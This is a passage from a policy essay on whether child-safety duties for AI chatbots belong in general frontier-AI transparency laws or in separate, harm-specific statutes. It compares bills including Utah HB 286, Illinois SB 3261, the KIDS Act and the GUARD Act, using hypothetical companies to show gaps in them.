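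Their idea extends to children only if the same managers handle both kinds of risk. This is plausible at a company like the hypothetical Northgate, which both trains models and runs a chatbot. Suppose Northgate has promised two tests before each launch, one on pathogens and one on conversations with suicidal teenagers, and the same vice-president waives both to meet a deadline. Two separate auditors might each report a single lapse. An auditor who read the whole launch file would see that the vice-president could overrule the safety staff whenever a deadline was close. The auditor could find this without knowing any child psychology, but would need some to judge whether the conversation test was worth running.

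The last argument is that if a company has to publish its plan, people outside can compare the plan with what the company does. A court can decide whether a statement in it was false, a parent can choose a different chatbot, and a school can write the company's promises into a contract. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have made it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework, partly so that existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic also noted that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. Fiefia applied the idea to children when he told the committee that the state was asking companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe".

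Few parents will read such a plan, but the argument depends on only a few attentive readers, such as a journalist, a rival company or a state attorney general. Whether companies behave better when such people read their plans is an empirical question.

### Utah's two plans

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required a public safety plan for catastrophic risks and a separate child protection plan. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) gives the text the committee approved. The public safety plan closely resembled New York's framework. The child protection plan would have applied to large frontier developers that operated a "covered chatbot", meaning a service that holds humanlike conversations, has at least a million monthly users and is foreseeably likely to attract minors. Northgate would have had to write a child protection plan, but Fernlight, the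 companion app company that rents Northgate's model, would not.

The bill defined a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot would behave towards a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Because this test treated the behaviour as if it were a person's, a court would not have had to decide whether software can intend anything. The bill also set no minimum number of victims, so the sixty teenagers in different towns whom a chatbot encouraged to injure themselves could have counted as sixty incidents. The definition fits slow harms less easily, because a chatbot that flatters a lonely child for a year may leave the child worse off without doing anything that would be reckless in a human friend.

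The child protection plan had to cover seven matters:

- use of national, international and industry standards;
- assessment of risks to children;
- measures to reduce those risks;
- use of outside assessors;
- updates to the plan;
- response to incidents;
- internal governance.

Fiefia had blamed Raine's death on a rushed release, yet the child safety plan did not have to cover how the company weighed risks to children when it decided to release a model. The public safety plan had to cover this for catastrophic risks. Another clause partly filled the gap by requiring the company to publish a summary of its child safety assessments and their results before putting a new or substantially modified model into a covered chatbot. A company that had skipped the tests would have had little to publish. This duty applied to any general-purpose model in the chatbot, including one trained with far fewer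 than 10^26 operations.

Under the bill, a developer would have had 15 days after discovering a child safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger applied only to critical safety incidents, which the bill defined in terms of stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes. If Northgate discovered that its chatbot was urging a particular child towards suicide, it would still have had 15 days to report this. The maximum penalties matched New York's. The bill also forbade misleading statements about risks to children and protected employees who reported a specific and substantial threat to a minor's health or safety.

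HB 286 did not require an audit. Fiefia told the committee that he had removed a mandatory third-party audit and a provision for creating safety protocol standards. The bill would still have made companies plan, disclose and report, but no outsider would have had to check their work. The committee recommended it by 8 votes to 0 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill mixed up the technical safety of frontier models with problems that concern whole products, such as child safety. However, the bill had separate plans and definitions for the two subjects, so the objection applies more to the shared reporting and penalties than to the plans.

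On February 12, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill it called "unfixable." The only reason it gave was that the bill conflicted with the president's AI agenda. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station. Fiefia said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the bill never reached a floor vote, and it died when the session closed on March 6. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill.

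President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal framework to override state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. By tying children to frontier models, Fiefia may have lost that exception. But Utah's separate bill on companion chatbots, HB 438, left out frontier models and also failed. It passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

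Tennessee's combined bill initially fared better. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* reports that an analyst for the Secure AI Project told a state council that the White House had reviewed the bill and legislators had incorporated its comments. The analyst argued that the bill fell within the exception because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not prescribe how to build models. The Tennessee House passed the bill in April, but BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate version as dead the same month.

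### Illinois's child safety incidents

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), sponsored by Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, combined public safety and child protection in one plan and kept an audit. The bill defined a child safety incident as "death or bodily injury to a minor" that results from a child safety risk. As in Utah, the definition of the risk included severe emotional distress, but the definition of the incident did not. A company would have had to plan for the possibility that its chatbot would cause a child severe emotional distress, but would not have had to report such a case unless the child was also physically hurt.

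| | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must plan for children | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million that operate a covered chatbot | Providers of a covered chatbot with revenue of at least $25 million |
| Reportable harm to a child | Death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress | Death or bodily injury |
| Deadline for reporting it | 15 days | 15 days |
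| Outside audit | None | Annual, for large frontier developers only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for large frontier developers, $50,000 for large chatbot providers |

The bill's drafters evidently meant the lower revenue threshold to reach companies like Fernlight that build on somebody else's model. But the bill's definition of a child safety risk covers only a frontier developer's model in a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". Fernlight would have had to publish a plan for child safety risks even though, read literally, the definition meant its own app could not pose any. A legislature could fix this by deleting a few words, but the mistake shows how easily drafters can carry a definition over from frontier developers to companies it does not fit.

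The bill's audit was in some ways more thorough than the one Illinois later enacted in SB 315. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its plan, identified passages too vague to check, judged whether redactions were reasonable and looked for misleading statements. But Fernlight would not have needed an auditor, and it is unclear whether Northgate's would have had to look at anything about children, because the audit clause refers to a "public safety plan" while the bill's defined term is a "public safety and child protection plan". The auditor needed expertise in corporate compliance and the safety of foundation models, but no knowledge of children. The developer would have had to keep the report and show it to the attorney general on request but, unlike under SB 315, would not have had to publish any of it.

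Anthropic came closest of any developer to endorsing a combined framework when it supported SB 3261, but its stated reasons had little to do with children. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Cesar Fernandez, who leads the company's state and local government relations, on the need for accountability, but Fernandez was criticizing a rival bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. SB 3261 provided for civil penalties when a company broke the act's own rules, such as by failing to report an incident, and gave parents no new right to sue. Munis overstated its reach in writing that it would hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress.

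Edly-Allen moved to SB 315 after negotiations that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that Edly-Allen attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from that process. Both companies supported SB 315, which has no child protection plan. In Utah, Fiefia had given up the audit and kept the plan for children. Illinois's negotiators kept the audit but not the plan, so neither state ended up with a law requiring an auditor to check how a company protects children.

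By June 2026, Anthropic had moved away from its 2025 position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and proposed a stronger federal framework. It named child safety as one issue that states should remain free to regulate. A company can support one combined law in Illinois and separate laws in Washington without contradicting itself, but Anthropic's later position lends little support to a single national framework for every harm.

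### A disclosure bill that goes beyond catastrophe

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 8094, the U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), in the House on March 26 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The bill takes a different approach to a general framework, with no definition of catastrophic risk. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to write rules on what companies must disclose about their models, and would require the FTC to review those rules every year after that.

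The disclosures would cover training data, intended purposes, foreseen risks, the monitoring of incidents and the results of evaluations. Companies would also describe how a model handles questions with a higher risk of inaccurate or harmful answers in twelve areas. These include medicine, weapons, elections and housing, and the twelfth is information about vulnerable populations, "including minors and seniors". As drafted, the twelfth area covers questions about minors, but it does not clearly cover how a chatbot responds to a minor who asks about something else or only wants company. The FTC might be able to cover these cases through the more general duty to describe foreseen risks.

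The bill reaches more companies than any of the state laws. A company is covered if it provides services from a model that meets any one of four tests:

- the model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, public health, consumer protection or similar interests;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through other companies' products;
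- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training used more than 10^26 operations.

Fernlight sells a service that runs on Northgate's model, so it would probably qualify because of that model's size. It would then have to link to Northgate's disclosures and publish its own account of any significant change or adaptation. A character with a romantic persona might well count as an adaptation. Fully open-source models are exempt.

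Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the bill, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safe models and privacy. Mental Health America, a nonprofit, also endorsed the bill. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought it was more likely to create new opportunities for lawsuits.

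H.R. 8094 extends disclosure to many harms but leaves out most of the other duties. Companies would not have to write a safety plan, follow one or hire an auditor, and they could run all the evaluations themselves. The bill could produce comparable child-safety test results from every large provider, but a company with poor results could publish them and carry on as before without breaking any rule.

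### When the plan itself is weak

The main objection to all these bills is that a company can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. Suppose Northgate's child protection plan promises to ask each new model twenty questions about self-harm and to launch it if eighteen of the answers are acceptable. If Northgate does this, an auditor would report full compliance, even though the test would never detect a chatbot that answers single questions well but, after three weeks of intimate conversation, agrees with a child that life is not worth living. Defenders of a general framework have three replies.

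One option is for the government to set minimum content for the plan. A list of topics in the statute, like the seven in HB 286, rules out only the emptiest plans, since even Northgate's twenty questions are a kind of assessment of risks to children. An agency can be more specific. If Congress extended the FRONTIER Act to children, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could include simulated conversations that last for weeks, which would fix Northgate's test. But each such requirement is a fixed rule about a particular harm and tends to go out of date, as Anthropic warned. Annual revision would reduce that problem but not remove it, and the general framework would by then contain many harm-specific rules.

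An assessor who judges adequacy could reject the twenty questions even if no rule prescribed a better test. SB 3261 contained the beginnings of a standard for such assessments. It required a large frontier developer to write a plan that would, if it worked, "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk", and barred the developer from deploying a model that posed such a risk. Neither duty covered children. A legislature could add "unreasonable child safety risk" to both. The word "unreasonable" might work better for children than the FRONTIER Act's weighing of total benefits against catastrophic risk, because a court could ask whether the company had passed up a cheap precaution.

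Someone would still have to judge whether a plan was adequate. The auditor in SB 3261 was to check compliance and clarity, so the attorney general would have had to prove in court that a plan was inadequate, probably after a child had been hurt. A licensed assessor could act earlier, as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act, but could not do much better than Northgate without a sound way to measure harms that develop over months. Of the three replies, adequacy assessment answers the objection most directly, but it also requires the most from assessors.

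Liability for false statements, by contrast, punishes only dishonesty. Northgate would break the law if it claimed to run twenty questions and ran ten, but not if it truthfully published a poor test. The rule might even encourage vagueness, since a promise to "take appropriate steps" is hard to prove false. SB 3261 addressed this problem by requiring the auditor to list any passage too unclear to check, but it set no specific penalty for having passages listed.

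Both state bills prohibited misleading omissions about risks to children as well as false statements. If Northgate published the good results from its twenty questions but left out internal data showing that its chatbot became dangerous in long conversations, the attorney general could argue that the omission was misleading. To prove it, the attorney general would need to get the internal data through an auditor, a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

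States can already bring cases of this kind under ordinary consumer protection law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, according to Associated Press coverage described in Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims. A mandatory child protection plan would help such lawsuits, because a company that now says little about children would have to make detailed statements that a court could compare with its records.

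## The case for rules aimed at particular harms

A lawsuit over a misleading child protection plan usually follows an injury. Supporters of harm-specific rules would rather the law forbid the dangerous conduct, or require a particular safeguard, before a child is harmed. The House of Representatives took this approach to chatbots on June 29, 2026, when it passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117.

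### Why forbid the conduct directly

Frontier AI laws require companies to look for dangers that may not have appeared yet. Some dangers to children have already appeared, according to the families suing over suicides. Legislators do not need a company's risk assessment to know that a chatbot should not coach a teenager in suicide methods, so they can prohibit it directly.

This reasoning works best for gross misconduct. It is weaker for emotional dependence, because people still disagree about how common it is and which children it harms. The KIDS Act itself would order a four-year federal study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health, which suggests that Congress does not yet know the answer.

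A rule against a particular harm also helps parents more than a published plan does. Suppose a mother finds Fernlight's companion app on her fourteen-year-old son's phone. If the law required only a child protection plan, she could look it up, learn that the company assesses risks to minors, and still not know whether to delete the app. A law forbidding sexual role-play with minors would give her son some protection even if she had never heard of Fernlight, though that protection would depend on enforcement.

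Specific rules are easier to enforce. An investigator could open an account, give an age of fourteen, type a sentence about suicide and see whether a crisis hotline number appears. Police use much the same method to check whether shops sell alcohol to minors. The investigator would not need access to Fernlight's records or an expert opinion on whether its safeguards were adequate. Fernlight could run the same check before releasing the product.

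Small firms are perhaps the best argument for rules aimed at particular harms. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue make sense for dangers that grow with a model's power, but a lonely child can become attached to a character that runs on a fairly weak model. Two people could download an open model, give it a flirtatious personality and attract 50,000 teenagers while earning very little. Neither the state frontier laws nor the FRONTIER Act's tiers would cover them, but a rule about the product would, because it applies to anyone who offers it.

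Simple product rules are also cheap to follow. Displaying a hotline number costs a two-person firm almost nothing, whereas an annual audit might cost more than the firm earns, so legislators can apply these rules to small firms without putting them out of business. More demanding rules, such as those requiring reliable age checks, lose this advantage because they cost more to follow. A regulator also still has to find hundreds of obscure apps before it can test them.

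### The KIDS Act's chatbot rules

The KIDS Act combines fourteen measures on children's safety and privacy online. One of them, the SAFE BOTs Act, deals with chatbots. It covers any business that provides a chatbot directly to consumers, whatever its size, unless the chat function is incidental to the service's main purpose. Fernlight and the two-person firm would both have to comply. The text that the House passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), defines a minor as anyone under 17 and gives providers five duties towards minors:

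- They may not provide a chatbot that tells a minor it is a licensed professional, unless that is true.
- They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system at the start of the minor's first interaction, and again whenever the minor asks.
- They must give details of a suicide and crisis hotline whenever the minor raises suicide.
- They must have reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot advises a break after three hours of continuous, uninterrupted use.
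- They must have reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation and abuse, and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

These duties apply if the provider knew, or should have known, that the user was a minor. In *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expect courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. If a Fernlight user complained about ninth-grade homework every evening, the company would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know the user was a minor. The FTC could seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of residents.

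An investigator with a test account could check the first three duties. The last two are harder to check because somebody has to judge whether a policy is reasonable. A direct rule was supposed to avoid such judgments, and the bill provides no outside assessor to make them.

The bill also leaves out some of the conduct that worries parents most. Its chatbot rules do not forbid a chatbot to encourage suicide. Fernlight would meet the hotline duty if its character showed the hotline number each time a child mentioned wanting to die, even if the character then agreed that life was not worth living.

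Sexual conversation is a less obvious gap. An earlier text on the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor required policies on "sexual material harmful to minors". The House version replaces this with "sexual exploitation and abuse", which it defines through federal offences such as enticement, child pornography and sex trafficking. Written sexual role-play between a fictional character and a fourteen-year-old may not meet any of these definitions.

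Issue One, an advocacy group that had supported earlier versions of the children's safety legislation, urged representatives to vote no. It called the chatbot rules a "pass for abusive AI chatbots" and considered the three-hour prompt weaker than limits some social media companies had adopted voluntarily. Both criticisms are that the rules are too weak, so stronger rules could answer them. A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Other senators have proposed chatbot rules in the SAFE KIDS Act.

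### An audit inside a harm-specific law

The KIDS Act shows that legislators can target particular harms and still require audits. Its longest-debated part is a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which applies to social media. Platforms would have to give minors the most protective settings by default, offer tools to parents, and answer reports of harm within ten days. They would also need reasonable policies on four harms to minors: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, the sale or use of drugs and other restricted products, and financial harm from deceptive practices.

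Each platform would have to undergo an independent audit within 18 months of enactment and every year after. The auditor would have to consult parents, mental health organisations and experts on freedom of expression. The audit would record how many users the platform knows to be minors, the mean and median time they spend on it, how often they or their parents use the safeguards, and how many reports of each kind of harm the platform receives. It would also describe the platform's policies and how it handles those reports.

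The required contents of this audit are mostly counts and descriptions, although Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, describes it as an audit of compliance. The auditor would have to consider best practice, but would not have to conclude whether the platform had obeyed the law or whether its policies were good enough. The audit is therefore closer to an annual census of children on the platform than to the compliance audit in Illinois or an IVO's adequacy assessment.

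The FTC would receive the results within 30 days. The public would get a shorter report within 45 days, giving the number of minors, the time they spent and their use of the safeguards. The platform could leave out the number of reports of harm, which is probably the figure parents would most want. The clause sets no conditions on the auditor's fee.

The audit would not cover chatbots, because KOSA applies to platforms whose main purpose is sharing user-made content. Fernlight would probably fall outside it, as would an assistant such as ChatGPT. Congress could extend the clause to chatbot providers without creating a general framework. An auditor could count how many minors use Fernlight each night, how often the hotline notice appears and how often the conversation about suicide continues afterwards. California's SB 1119 already combines rules for companion chatbots with outside child safety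 audits, and the European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms.

### A notice law and a ban

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is less strict than a ban but stricter than the SAFE BOTs Act in several ways. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator may run one only if it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it on its website.

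Under California's SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. SB 243 therefore applies two tools of a general framework, publication and reporting, to a single harm.

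The GUARD Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot providers to verify every user's age and to bar minors from AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. It would also impose fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that may draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

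| | California SB 243 | SAFE BOTs Act | GUARD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions for minors | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol to prevent such content and refer users to help | Hotline details when a minor raises suicide | Fines for offering a chatbot that encourages it |
| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | At least every three hours for known minors | At first use and when a minor asks | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes |
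| Age verification | Not required | Not required | Required for all users |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Passed the House; not law | Not law |

The California law depends on the company knowing that a user is a minor, so a company might prefer not to find out. The SAFE BOTs Act handles this better because a company that should have known must also comply. The GUARD Act removes the problem by requiring companies to check users' ages, but adults then have to prove their age too.

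The GUARD Act may yet pass as part of a larger bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included a version of it in the wide-ranging bill described in the next part of this debate. Her version has a section that would prohibit minors from using AI companions.

### The dispute over a duty of care

A duty of care combines features of both approaches. The legislature names the harms, as in a harm-specific law, and the company must take reasonable steps to prevent them but chooses those steps itself, as under a general framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's version of KOSA would require a platform to take reasonable care, when designing or introducing a feature, to prevent and limit certain harms to minors from that feature.

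The Senate sponsors want this duty to make platforms reduce psychological harms, including depression, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*. None of these is among the House bill's four harms. Suppose a girl watches a few dieting videos and a platform's recommendation system then fills her feed with more extreme ones. The House bill would let her opt out of the recommendations but would not require a policy on eating disorders. The Senate bill would let a regulator ask whether the platform had taken reasonable care in designing the system. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* reported that supporters see the duty as essential to holding companies responsible for features such as endless scrolling.

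House negotiators left out the duty of care because critics feared it would push platforms to censor speech that the First Amendment protects. A platform cannot predict which post will deepen a particular teenager's depression, and deleting a post costs far less than a lawsuit. The cheapest way to show reasonable care might be to hide everything about depression, including advice from teenagers who have recovered. The House bill requires policies that "address" its four harms, and expressly rules out reading that requirement as a duty of care.

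The Senate text ties the duty to design features instead of individual posts, which is meant to answer this objection. That works well for endless scrolling, which a platform can switch off for minors without removing any posts, but less well for recommendations, which a platform may only be able to make safer by showing fewer posts on some subjects. The House negotiators' fear was therefore reasonable, but it hardly justified dropping the duty for every feature.

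The balance is different for chatbots because the company's own product writes the replies. Fernlight can stop a character from encouraging self-harm without silencing another user. But making its characters refuse to discuss sadness at all could still harm a child who has nobody else to tell.

Blackburn's U.S. Senate bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, would impose a duty of care on every chatbot developer, regardless of size. Developers would have to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating chatbots to prevent harms to users. The duty would cover harms that the developer could reasonably have foreseen and to which the chatbot's design, development or operation contributed. It would protect adults as well as children.

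The bill would also have the FTC write rules on the minimum safeguards a developer needs. These could help small firms, which would otherwise have to guess what a court might consider reasonable, and would give investigators specific requirements to check. The duty of reasonable care would still cover harms that the rules missed. It would probably apply to a developer whose chatbot showed the hotline number and then encouraged suicide, but courts would have to decide what reasonable care means case by case, sometimes after a child had died.

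### The bill in the Senate

The KIDS Act has stalled mainly because it lacks a duty of care. The House passed it under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and it cleared that threshold by 11 votes. In the Senate, it needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, as EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* explains. A week before the House vote, Blumenthal, who also sponsors KOSA in the Senate, called the revised House text "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

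Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who helped negotiate the House text, argued that states could still pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. The Senate sponsors were not satisfied. On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent its own version of KOSA to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced four proposals that day, on subjects including addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

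The two chambers still had no agreement in October, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that Erin Houchin hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise. By mid-November, some senators were looking to the annual defence bill instead. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that the Senate's version included a measure to make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms. This measure would help some children even if the KIDS Act failed, but it would not set rules for what a companion chatbot may tell a teenager. The KIDS Act faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

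### Europe's ban on nudification apps

The European Union's experience suggests that general rules can miss even a harm that almost nobody defends. Its AI Act has imposed general duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a category meant for large-scale dangers. Legislators still decided they needed a specific ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

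An amendment that took effect in July 2026 added the ban to the AI Act. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced that month, and it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The general duties left two gaps. First, the duties on systemic risk apply only to companies that train powerful models. A nudification app can run on a small image generator, or on one that its maker downloaded, so the maker may be exempt. Fernlight would escape the FRONTIER Act for a similar reason. Second, a developer that must assess and reduce a risk still has some choice over how far to reduce it, whereas a ban requires it to stop.

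A supporter of general frameworks could fairly reply that the EU used both approaches, keeping its general duties and adding the ban to the same law. The ban is also a somewhat favorable example for harm-specific rules, because a nudification app has an obvious purpose that a statute can describe. A ban on making a child emotionally dependent would be much harder to draft. The nudification ban has applied for only a few days, so nobody yet knows whether it will drive these apps out of the European market or merely to foreign websites.

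### How a product change can escape a rule

Suppose a state wants to stop companion apps from making children feel guilty about leaving. It enacts this rule: "A chatbot may not send a minor a message expressing sadness or disappointment that the minor is ending a conversation." Fernlight's characters have been sending such messages, so the company removes them within a week. An investigator tests the app and finds no violation.

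A month later, Fernlight gives each character an animated face. When a child moves to close the app, the character says a cheerful goodbye while its eyes fill with tears. Fernlight's lawyers can argue that the face is not a message. If the state amends the rule to cover images, Fernlight can have the character start telling a secret and promise to finish it tomorrow. The child may find it just as hard to leave, even though the character expresses no sadness.

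The state could instead forbid "any feature that pressures a minor to continue using a chatbot". That would probably cover all three versions, but an investigator could no longer determine whether a chatbot breaks the rule just by using a test account, because someone would have to decide whether an unfinished story is pressure or ordinary entertainment. As the state closes the loopholes, its rule becomes more like a duty of care and loses much of the clarity that was its advantage.

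The SAFE BOTs Act has a similar weakness in its three-hour rule, which applies only to "continuous and uninterrupted" use. Fernlight could interrupt every conversation after two hours and fifty minutes with a one-minute change of scene, then argue that the three hours had restarted. A regulator might reject such an obvious trick, but Fernlight could still defend it in court.

A rule is much harder to evade when it describes the harmful conduct rather than one technique for producing it. If the law forbids chatbots to engage in sexual role-play with minors, for example, a company cannot avoid the rule by changing a chatbot's face or schedule. Legislators can therefore limit evasion by writing rules about what a chatbot must never do to a child, and using a broader duty for harms such as dependence that companies can produce in many ways.

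### Rules that grow old

Rules about techniques also become obsolete. A law that counts hours of continuous use assumes that a child's conversations have a clear start and end. It would make little sense for a voice assistant that stays on all day and speaks for a few seconds at a time. The rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is AI already does little for a teenager who chose to download a companion app and knows what it is.

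Congress is slow to correct such mistakes. The KIDS Act includes an update of the 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Bernard notes that both houses have debated versions of this update and of KOSA for more than four years. If the first list of chatbot rules took as long to revise, it would apply to products that did not exist when Congress wrote it.

Legislators can reduce the problem by leaving the technical details to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act does with its minimum requirements for frameworks. The SAFE BOTs Act sets the three hours in the statute, so the FTC could not change that number if research showed one hour was safer. Blackburn's bill is more adaptable here because the FTC would write the minimum safeguards.

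### What teenagers might lose

The broadest rules could take away things that help teenagers. A shy sixteen-year-old boy might practise Spanish by talking about football, school and sometimes a bad day with a chatbot that plays a friend in Madrid. The GUARD Act's definition of a companion includes chatbots designed to simulate friendship, so the provider might have to exclude him even if the character had never said anything harmful. A cautious company could also remove warmth and humour from its general assistant for everyone under 18, to avoid a dispute over whether it had built a companion.

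Supporters of a ban could answer that companies have had time to make AI companions safe for children and have not done so, and that children can take the Spanish lessons without a simulated friend. This is a serious argument as long as the dangers include suicide. But a ban would also affect children who use companions without trouble, and some of the children it excludes may move to apps run by companies that ignore American law. Nobody can yet weigh these effects with much confidence. The federal study in the KIDS Act would take four years, which is too long to wait before acting on an obvious danger.

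The KIDS Act's chatbot rules do not require companies to keep minors from resources about preventing the harms it lists, so a child could still ask a chatbot how to refuse drugs or report abuse. This exception would not help anyone whom the GUARD Act would bar from AI companions altogether.

A narrower rule would take less away from teenagers. If Congress banned sexual role-play with minors and the encouragement of self-harm, the sixteen-year-old could keep talking to his friend in Madrid, and Fernlight would have to remove conduct that parents don't want. Emotional dependence would still be difficult to regulate, because the warmth that makes a character pleasant to talk to may also make it hard to leave.

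## The case for separate regimes, and what states could still do

A legislator can support both strict chatbot rules for children and audits of frontier developers without putting them in one law. Federal auditors would then assess only catastrophic risk, and Congress or the states would protect children through other laws. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. Section 9 would displace some state laws on catastrophic risk but let states keep protecting minors.

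### Different work for different auditors

An assessor needs biologists and security specialists to judge whether Northgate's model could help somebody make a pathogen, and people who have worked with children to judge whether its chatbot makes a lonely thirteen-year-old more dependent. Few organisations employ both. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, as long as the IVO stays responsible for the whole. A child psychologist could assess the chatbot's effect on children, but the partner who signs the report might be a computer scientist who cannot tell whether the psychologist did the work well.

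Assessing catastrophic risks and assessing risks to children also involve different evidence. Assessors of catastrophic risk can't wait for a pandemic to learn whether a safeguard works, so they rely heavily on tests of what a model can do, and publishing some of those tests in full would be dangerous. Much of the evidence about children is in chat logs and complaints that accumulate after release. An auditor would have to read what children had confided to a chatbot, which raises privacy problems that a pathogen test does not. Secrecy rules written for weapons tests might also let a company hide how its chatbot answers suicidal teenagers.

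The two kinds of audit would also cover different companies. Florida Republican Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress lowered the thresholds far enough to include Fernlight, many small firms with no frontier model would have to write plans about nerve agents. Congress could instead give Fernlight its own duties, but that would amount to a separate regime inside the same statute.

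Even where one company needs both kinds of audit, an assessor who does both may do them badly. Suppose Northgate's IVO has twelve people who divide their time equally among weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Congress then requires the IVO to assess four harms to children as well, and Northgate pays the same fee. If the team still divides its time equally, each of the original subjects gets less than half the time it had before. A larger fee would help only if the IVO could find more qualified people to hire.

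Those people are scarce. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It limited its proposed duties to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. It chose these because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and could happen soon. A child's suicide also fits that description, on a smaller scale. The shortage of assessors is therefore a better reason for leaving children out than Anthropic's criteria are.

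A drawback of separate regimes is that two auditors might each find one waived test without learning that the same vice-president waived both. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring the auditors to share findings about management. Making one small team expert in both virology and adolescent psychology would be harder.

### Whether a narrow bill is easier to pass

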